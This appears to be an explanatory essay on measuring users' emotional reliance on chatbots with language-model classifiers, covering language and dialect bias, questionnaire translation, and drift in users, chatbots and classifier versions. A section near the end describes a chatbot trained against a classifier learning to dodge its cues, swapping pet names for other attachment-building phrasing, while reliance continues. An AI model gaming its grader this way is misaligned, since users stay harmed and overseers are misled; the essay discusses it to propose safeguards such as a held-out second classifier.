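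Predicting an emotion is a different task from detecting reliance in a long conversation, but the result is still a reason for developers to test the language of the prompt as well as its wording. They could run the same question in English and Spanish on the same Spanish conversations. If the labels often differ, at least one version is producing wrong labels. Even if they match, both versions could be applying English-speaking norms to Spanish speakers.

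### What a transcript leaves out

In Advanced Voice Mode, a single model processes the user's speech directly, so ChatGPT can respond to a trembling voice. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on text transcripts of these conversations, which don't show whether a user who said "I'm fine" was laughing or crying.

In some dialects, stress changes a word's meaning. A speaker of African American Vernacular English who says "I been lonely", with heavy stress on "been", means that the loneliness began long ago and continues. If the stress isn't marked in writing, a reader may take the sentence to mean "I've been lonely", which could refer to the past week.

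Speech recognition adds further errors. Dorn and colleagues cite earlier work that found Zoom's automatic captions significantly less accurate for AAVE. If transcripts of spoken ChatGPT conversations have the same weakness, the classifier will be labelling inaccurate text in a dialect that it may misclassify even when the transcript is correct.

Transcripts lose the speaker's tone of voice, which could also explain part of the gap in emotional cues between typed and spoken messages in the OpenAI and MIT trial. The trial team had audio as well as text, so it could measure how much emotion the transcripts leave out. One group would label the transcripts, another would label the recordings, and the team would compare the two sets of labels.

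### Age, gender and neurodivergence

ChatGPT doesn't collect users' gender, as Phang and colleagues note, so OpenAI would find it hard to test whether its classifiers work equally well for men and women on the platform. The trial did record gender, and it had almost equal numbers of men and women. The team could check whether conversations by men and women with the same loneliness score trigger the loneliness classifier equally often. If women triggered it more, the classifier might be detecting a greater willingness to write about loneliness.

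The same comparison would be useful across age groups. A teenager who writes "I would literally die without you" after getting help with chemistry homework is probably exaggerating, while an 80-year-old widower who writes it may not be. The trial's largest age group was 31 to 40, so its data would be little help in judging either case.

A label of reliance can be correct for a neurodivergent user and still mislead. Sharma and colleagues describe a group with severe reliance who consulted Claude before almost every action, and one illustrative remark is "my brain cannot hold structure alone". A person with ADHD could say this about any planning aid, including a paper diary. Such a person may need Claude to get through the day, which meets the schema's criterion, but not rely on it for comfort or company. Counting them as emotionally reliant would confuse support for a disability with emotional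 attachment.

### How psychologists adapt a questionnaire

In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) used a standard procedure in psychology to translate the LLM-D12, a questionnaire that measures reliance on chatbots for decisions and for companionship. A bilingual team member translated the items into Spanish, and a second bilingual researcher reviewed the translation. A bilingual academic who had never seen the scale then translated the Spanish back into English. The senior author compared both versions with the original and corrected the discrepancies.

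A good translation is not enough, because people in two countries can understand a sentence in the same way and still differ in what their answer reveals about them. The usual statistical model of an answer is:

answer = starting point + loading × dependency + error

The *starting point* is how strongly people agree with an item at a fixed baseline level of dependency, and the *loading* is how much their agreement rises as dependency increases. Researchers first check whether the items form the same groups in each country, then whether the loadings are equal, and finally whether the starting points are equal. If the starting points differ, a higher average in Spain could mean only that Spaniards agree with the item more readily.

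Tran and colleagues gave the Spanish version to 386 people living in Spain, all of whom used a chatbot almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. The items formed the expected two groups, decisions and companionship, though the model fitted the data only moderately well. One measure of fit, the CFI, was 0.91, just above the usual minimum of 0.90. Another, the RMSEA, for which lower is better, was 0.10. The team had used 0.08 as its example of poor fit when planning the sample size, but argues that the RMSEA often overstates how poorly models of this kind fit.

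The item "I share details about my private life with it" had the highest average of the six companionship items, 2.90 on a scale from 1 to 6. But its loading was only 0.57, compared with 0.92 for an item about feeling less alone, and Tran and colleagues report that the item was more weakly related to companionship in Spain than in the other language versions. Spanish users who confide in a chatbot may therefore be less likely to treat it as a companion than British users who confide in one. A classifier that counts private disclosures as a sign of companionship could overestimate companionship in Spain.

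Tran and colleagues compare their results with those of the British and Arabic versions and conclude that the Spanish scale allows comparison across cultures. The similar structure is encouraging but doesn't justify comparing average scores. To justify that, researchers would need to fit one model to all the samples and test whether requiring equal loadings and intercepts across samples makes the fit clearly worse.

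### An equivalent test for a classifier

A developer could test a classifier in much the same way. It would ask users in each language for permission to read their conversations, then have native speakers from those users' communities label the conversations, using the same definition for every language. It would then compare the classifier's sensitivity and specificity between languages. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the differences in the invented example, it would need about 2,300 non-reliant users and 30 reliant ones in each language. The reliant users would be harder to find, because at a true rate of 0.5 per cent, a random sample would need about 6,000 people to include 30 of them.

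Users who never mention their reliance may be more common in some cultures than in others, and even native speakers can't identify them from transcripts. The developer should therefore also give users a questionnaire that measures dependence, and compare people who have the same score but speak different languages. If Spanish speakers trigger the classifier less often than English speakers with equal scores, the classifier is probably missing signs of reliance in Spanish. This comparison works only if the questionnaire measures dependence the same way in each language, so psychologists would have to finish testing it first.

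An easier test is to translate a set of English conversations into Spanish and run the classifier on both versions. The users are the same people in the same state, so any consistent change in the labels must come from the language or the translation. Bilingual readers could check whether the translation changed the meaning, for example by turning a casual "cheers, love" into a declaration of love. But the Spanish versions would still reflect what English speakers choose to tell a chatbot, so the developer would also need to test the classifier on conversations that Spanish speakers wrote themselves.

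## Changes over time in users, chatbots and classifiers

A classifier may make more mistakes on one year's chat logs than on another's, just as it may make more mistakes in one language than in another. Suppose a developer reports that 0.10 per cent of conversations involved emotional reliance last year and 0.20 per cent this year. Reliance may have doubled, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

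### Why a measured rate moves

When a classifier flags a larger share of chats over time, the reason may be that more users have become emotionally reliant on the chatbot. For example, a man who asked ChatGPT only for recipes in January may write in December that he can't face a Sunday without talking to it.

The users may also be different people. If a companion app closed and its customers moved to ChatGPT, some of them would write things like "you're all I have since they shut Mia down". The rate on ChatGPT would rise even if nobody had become more reliant.

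People may also start to express the same state in different words. After a run of news stories about chatbot addiction, someone delighted with a spreadsheet formula might jokingly type "ok I'm officially addicted to you", which would raise the measured rate of reliance. Other users might read the same stories and stop admitting how much they rely on the chatbot, which would lower it.

Finally, the developer may have replaced the classifier's underlying model or edited its prompt. The old version might flag "You're my best friend, did you know that?", while the new version treats it as banter and does not flag it.

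The true rate changes when users become more reliant or when many reliant users join. New wording and a new classifier change the sensitivity and specificity instead, and when reliance is rare, a tiny drop in specificity can double the measured rate. In both years in the table, 0.1 per cent of a million conversations involve reliance, and the classifier catches 80 per cent of those.

| | Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Measured rate |
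|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 99.98% | 800 | 200 | 0.10% |
| This year | 99.88% | 800 | 1,199 | 0.20% |

A classifier can also become less accurate when the text it classifies changes, as happened with older models that detect depression from social media posts. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained models on one platform and found that they did substantially worse on others. Prompted classifiers may be less affected because they are not trained on a single platform's posts. But developers still adjust the prompts to work on the conversations they have, so accuracy may still fall if later conversations are different.

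### The rise in Anthropic's feedback data

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends using conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. They sampled 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 a month except in the incomplete final month. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

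The size of the rise is hard to state because the paper gives the starting rates only in charts. The combined rates for disempowerment potential and for amplifying factors both stayed below 10 per cent. Vulnerability rose the most among the amplifying factors, and moderate vulnerability reached about 4 per cent of rated conversations by November 2025. Attachment and reliance, the two factors closest to emotional reliance, rose less.

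The team used the same classifiers and prompts for every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise. The classifiers could still make different mistakes on newer conversations. For example, the team replaced all images with a placeholder, so if users sent more screenshots in later months, the classifiers would have had less context.

Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations for the rise in rates. Personal topics became more common in the feedback and software development less common, but the rates also rose within the high-risk topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the rise. Users may have become more comfortable disclosing vulnerability, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. The team thinks it unlikely that users' lives had simply become harder.

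Another possibility is that Claude improved, so fewer people sent feedback about basic failures and personal conversations made up a larger share of the rest. This fits the rise in the share of thumbs up, from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later. But a rough calculation suggests that the effect is small. If the share rose only because complaints disappeared, about ten of the original 24 thumbs down per 100 ratings would have to go. A rate of 4 per cent would then rise to only about 4.4 per cent, even if none of the lost complaints involved disempowerment. The effect could be larger if users also stopped rating routine successes.

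The sharp increase came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues point out that it happened gradually over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree too readily, has declined across generations of Claude. Sycophantic validation was the most common way the flagged conversations could distort users' beliefs. If Claude was becoming less sycophantic while the flagged share rose, the cause is more likely to be a change in the users or in what they chose to rate.

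The team also checked whether topics became more popular as they became more disempowering. In mental health and psychology, the monthly flagged rate correlated at 0.92 with the topic's share of all feedback. Any two figures that both rise steadily over 14 months will correlate strongly, whatever the cause, so this result is consistent with users preferring such conversations but doesn't show that they do.

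The sample of ordinary conversations from December 2025 can't extend this series, because people who rate conversations aren't typical of all users. It could start a new series if Anthropic scores later samples the same way.

### When the chatbot changes

Changes to a chatbot affect its users' messages as well as its own, because people respond to what they have just read or heard. These changes also affect who talks to the chatbot and how.

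A new voice mode can raise the overall rate of flagged conversations just by becoming popular. Suppose a classifier flags 1 per cent of text conversations and 5 per cent of voice conversations, a gap within the range that OpenAI found for most of its classifiers. If voice grows from 5 to 20 per cent of all conversations, the overall rate rises from 1.2 to 1.8 per cent, although neither mode's rate has changed. Developers can avoid this confusion by reporting the text and voice rates separately.

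People may also use a new feature differently once they get used to it. Phang and colleagues found that conversations in the older Standard Voice Mode triggered the classifiers slightly more often than those in Advanced Voice Mode. They suggest that users may not yet have been used to the newer mode. If so, the rate at which Advanced Voice Mode conversations triggered the classifiers would probably rise for a while after launch, and the first few months of data would be a poor guide to the long-term trend.

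Changing a chatbot's voice or personality can reveal attachment that was already there. In OpenAI's survey, heavy users reported slightly more distress than others about changes to the model, including its voice or personality. If a developer replaced a familiar voice, some users might write "what have you done to her?", and an attachment classifier would flag people who had never mentioned their attachment before. The measured rate of attachment would jump that week, even though the attachment might have formed months earlier.

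OpenAI's update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 may have had the opposite effect. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to retrain the model to respond better to people in distress and guide them towards real-world support. It says the update reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80 per cent.

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT, "I'd rather talk to you than my sister." The old model might have replied that it was always there for them, and the user might have answered with more affection. The new model might ask when they last saw their sister, and the next ten messages might be about her. The classifier would then flag a smaller share of the user's messages. The user may be growing closer to their sister, or may have decided not to tell ChatGPT such things again. Either would lower the share, so researchers couldn't tell from comparing September with November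 2025 whether the retraining had made people less reliant.

### When the classifier changes

Developers regularly move to newer language models, and the same prompt can produce different labels on a new model. Several 2026 studies measured such changes in models that judge text. None tested prompts for emotional reliance, but they give an idea of how large the changes can be.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays and found that scores shifted between the older and newer model in all five pairs compared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, on a 1,000-point scale. If a school switched from one to the other between two year groups, its scores would fall steeply even if the students wrote equally well. Sharma and colleagues graded conversations with Claude Opus 4.5, whose essay scores differed from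 those of Opus 4.6 by only 19 points.

Nineteen points is about a tenth of a standard deviation of the human scores. Even a shift that small can have a large effect on how many conversations a classifier for a rare attribute flags, because it flags only the extreme end of the scale. Suppose a classifier gives each conversation a reliance score, the scores follow a bell curve, and the classifier's cutoff flags the top 0.1 per cent. If a new version raised every score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the flagged share would rise to 0.14 per cent. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations would raise it to 0.26 per cent.

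Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a shift of about that size between two versions of Qwen, an openly available model, when both scored machine-learning research proposals. The newer version was more lenient, contrary to the common assumption they were testing, that newer models are stricter. Newer models aren't necessarily more accurate either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive releases of MiniMax models on judgment tasks and found no robust gain from one release to the next.

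Updating a model may change more than its average score. The newer version of Gemma, Google's open model, was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones than its predecessor, so shifting every score by a fixed amount would not make the versions agree. The newer version of Mistral-Small gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific reasons for each one. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, so developers need to test a new model with the exact prompt they plan to use.

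A new version of a reliance classifier could also flag the same number of conversations as before, but different ones. Because the published rate would stay the same, readers couldn't tell from it that the classifier was now detecting romantic role-play, for example, instead of distress about losing access.

### When the classifier becomes a target

Developers can use a classifier both to measure reliance and to improve a chatbot. In one common form of training, the chatbot produces several replies, the classifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A reply can score well because it helps the user, or because it avoids the signs that the classifier detects.

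If the classifier looks for pet names, the trained chatbot might stop calling people "sweetie" and write "I was hoping you'd come back tonight" instead. The pet-name rate would fall to zero, but the replies would encourage attachment as much as before.

Training a chatbot can also remove cues from users' messages. If a chatbot changes the subject whenever someone mentions being lonely, users will probably stop mentioning it, and the measured rate will fall even if they are as lonely as before.

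A launch test can have a similar effect without any training. If a team builds ten versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the fewest flags, it may choose the version whose replies the classifier most often misjudges.

An experiment by Sharma and colleagues illustrates the risk of using the same grader to choose replies and to evaluate them. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had Claude Opus 4.5 grade them. For comparison, they included a rule that always favoured replies graded as safe. That rule is bound to lower the measured rate of disempowering replies, even if many of the grades are wrong.

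Training chatbots on users' ratings could push the rate up instead. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

OpenAI uses language models to grade its test of whether ChatGPT's replies encourage emotional dependence. Its addendum on the October update reports a large improvement on this test but doesn't say whether the company also used the graders in training. If it did, the improvement would be weaker evidence that the replies had become better for users.

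A chatbot trained to lower the rate of reliance that a classifier detects may learn to avoid the classifier's cues without making users less reliant. To check for this, a developer could keep a second classifier, with a different prompt and underlying model, and never use it for training or release decisions. If the first classifier's rate fell but the second's didn't, the chatbot would probably have learned to avoid the first classifier's cues. If both rates fell, users might still be reliant but have stopped talking about it, so the developer would also need to survey them.

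### Keeping a series comparable

The simplest way to keep a classifier from changing over time is to save the exact model, prompt, settings and rule for combining labels, and use them for every period. Researchers who depend on a company's hosted model can't always do this. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through a study when the provider classed it as a legacy model. Some model names also refer to whichever version the provider currently offers. Researchers can avoid both problems by using a model they can download and store.

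Developers will eventually want to replace even a pinned classifier. They can keep the series consistent by rescoring all the old conversations with the new version, if they still have them. A company that deletes conversations to protect privacy has to prepare for the change in advance.

Developers can prepare by building a fixed reference set of conversations that users have agreed to share and people have labelled. They then run each new version of the classifier on this set before using it. Since the conversations and labels stay the same, any consistent change in the results must come from the classifier.

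Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used this approach to distinguish a change in a judge from a change in the product it judged. The method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 test runs and never attributed the change to the product. Li also warns against running an ordinary statistical test every time a new score arrives, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, this practice raised an alarm in 75 per cent of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method limits the overall risk of a false alarm, however often someone checks the results.

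The reference set must be much larger for emotional reliance than for essays. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, and that the smallest shift needed about 100. Zhang and Yang propose a check that uses about 200 scores. But a classifier whose specificity had fallen to 99.88 per cent would still have a 79 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 200 conversations without reliance. The reference set should therefore include many known cases of reliance, and thousands of conversations that a classifier could easily mistake for it, such as warm thanks, role-play and complaints about broken code.

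The developer should also run the old and new versions of the classifier on the same live conversations for a while. Nobody has to read the conversations, and with a million of them, a jump in the share flagged from 0.10 to 0.20 per cent would be obvious.

This overlap measures the gap between the two versions, but it doesn't show how to join their results into one series. Suppose the new version reports twice the old rate, as in the earlier example, and the true rate later rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The new version will report 0.28 per cent, where the old one would have reported 0.18. Halving the new figure gives 0.14 per cent, which is too low. Subtracting the original gap of 0.10 percentage points gives the correct 0.18 per cent, because the extra flags are false alarms and their number hardly depends on how many people are reliant. If the new version had instead doubled the rate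 by catching twice as many real cases, halving would be correct. To choose the right correction, people need to read some conversations that only one version flagged.

Developers also need to collect new human labels regularly, because a fixed reference set won't contain next year's slang or replies from the next chatbot. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of the flags were right before specificity fell and 40 per cent afterwards. Reading 50 flagged conversations from users who gave permission would probably be enough to notice such a drop. Human readers' standards may also change. A developer could check this by mixing in some conversations from earlier rounds without telling the readers which ones.

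Finally, the developer should survey users repeatedly with the same questions. Each round should include a new random sample, to show how the whole population is changing, and some people from earlier rounds. OpenAI's November 2024 survey could serve as a first round, though it would need a better sample than people who chose to answer a pop-up.

Together, these checks can help to separate the four explanations for a rising rate.

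| What changed | Labels on the reference set | Answers in repeated surveys |
|---|---|---|
| The same users became more reliant | Stay the same | Show more reliance, including among people surveyed before |
| More reliant people joined | Stay the same | Show more reliance overall, but not among people surveyed before |
| Users began to write differently | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| The developer changed the classifier | Change | Stay the same |

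The results are much harder to interpret if a developer updates the chatbot and the classifier at the same time. A developer that has to change both should keep running the old classifier on the new chatbot's conversations until it has enough data to compare the two versions.
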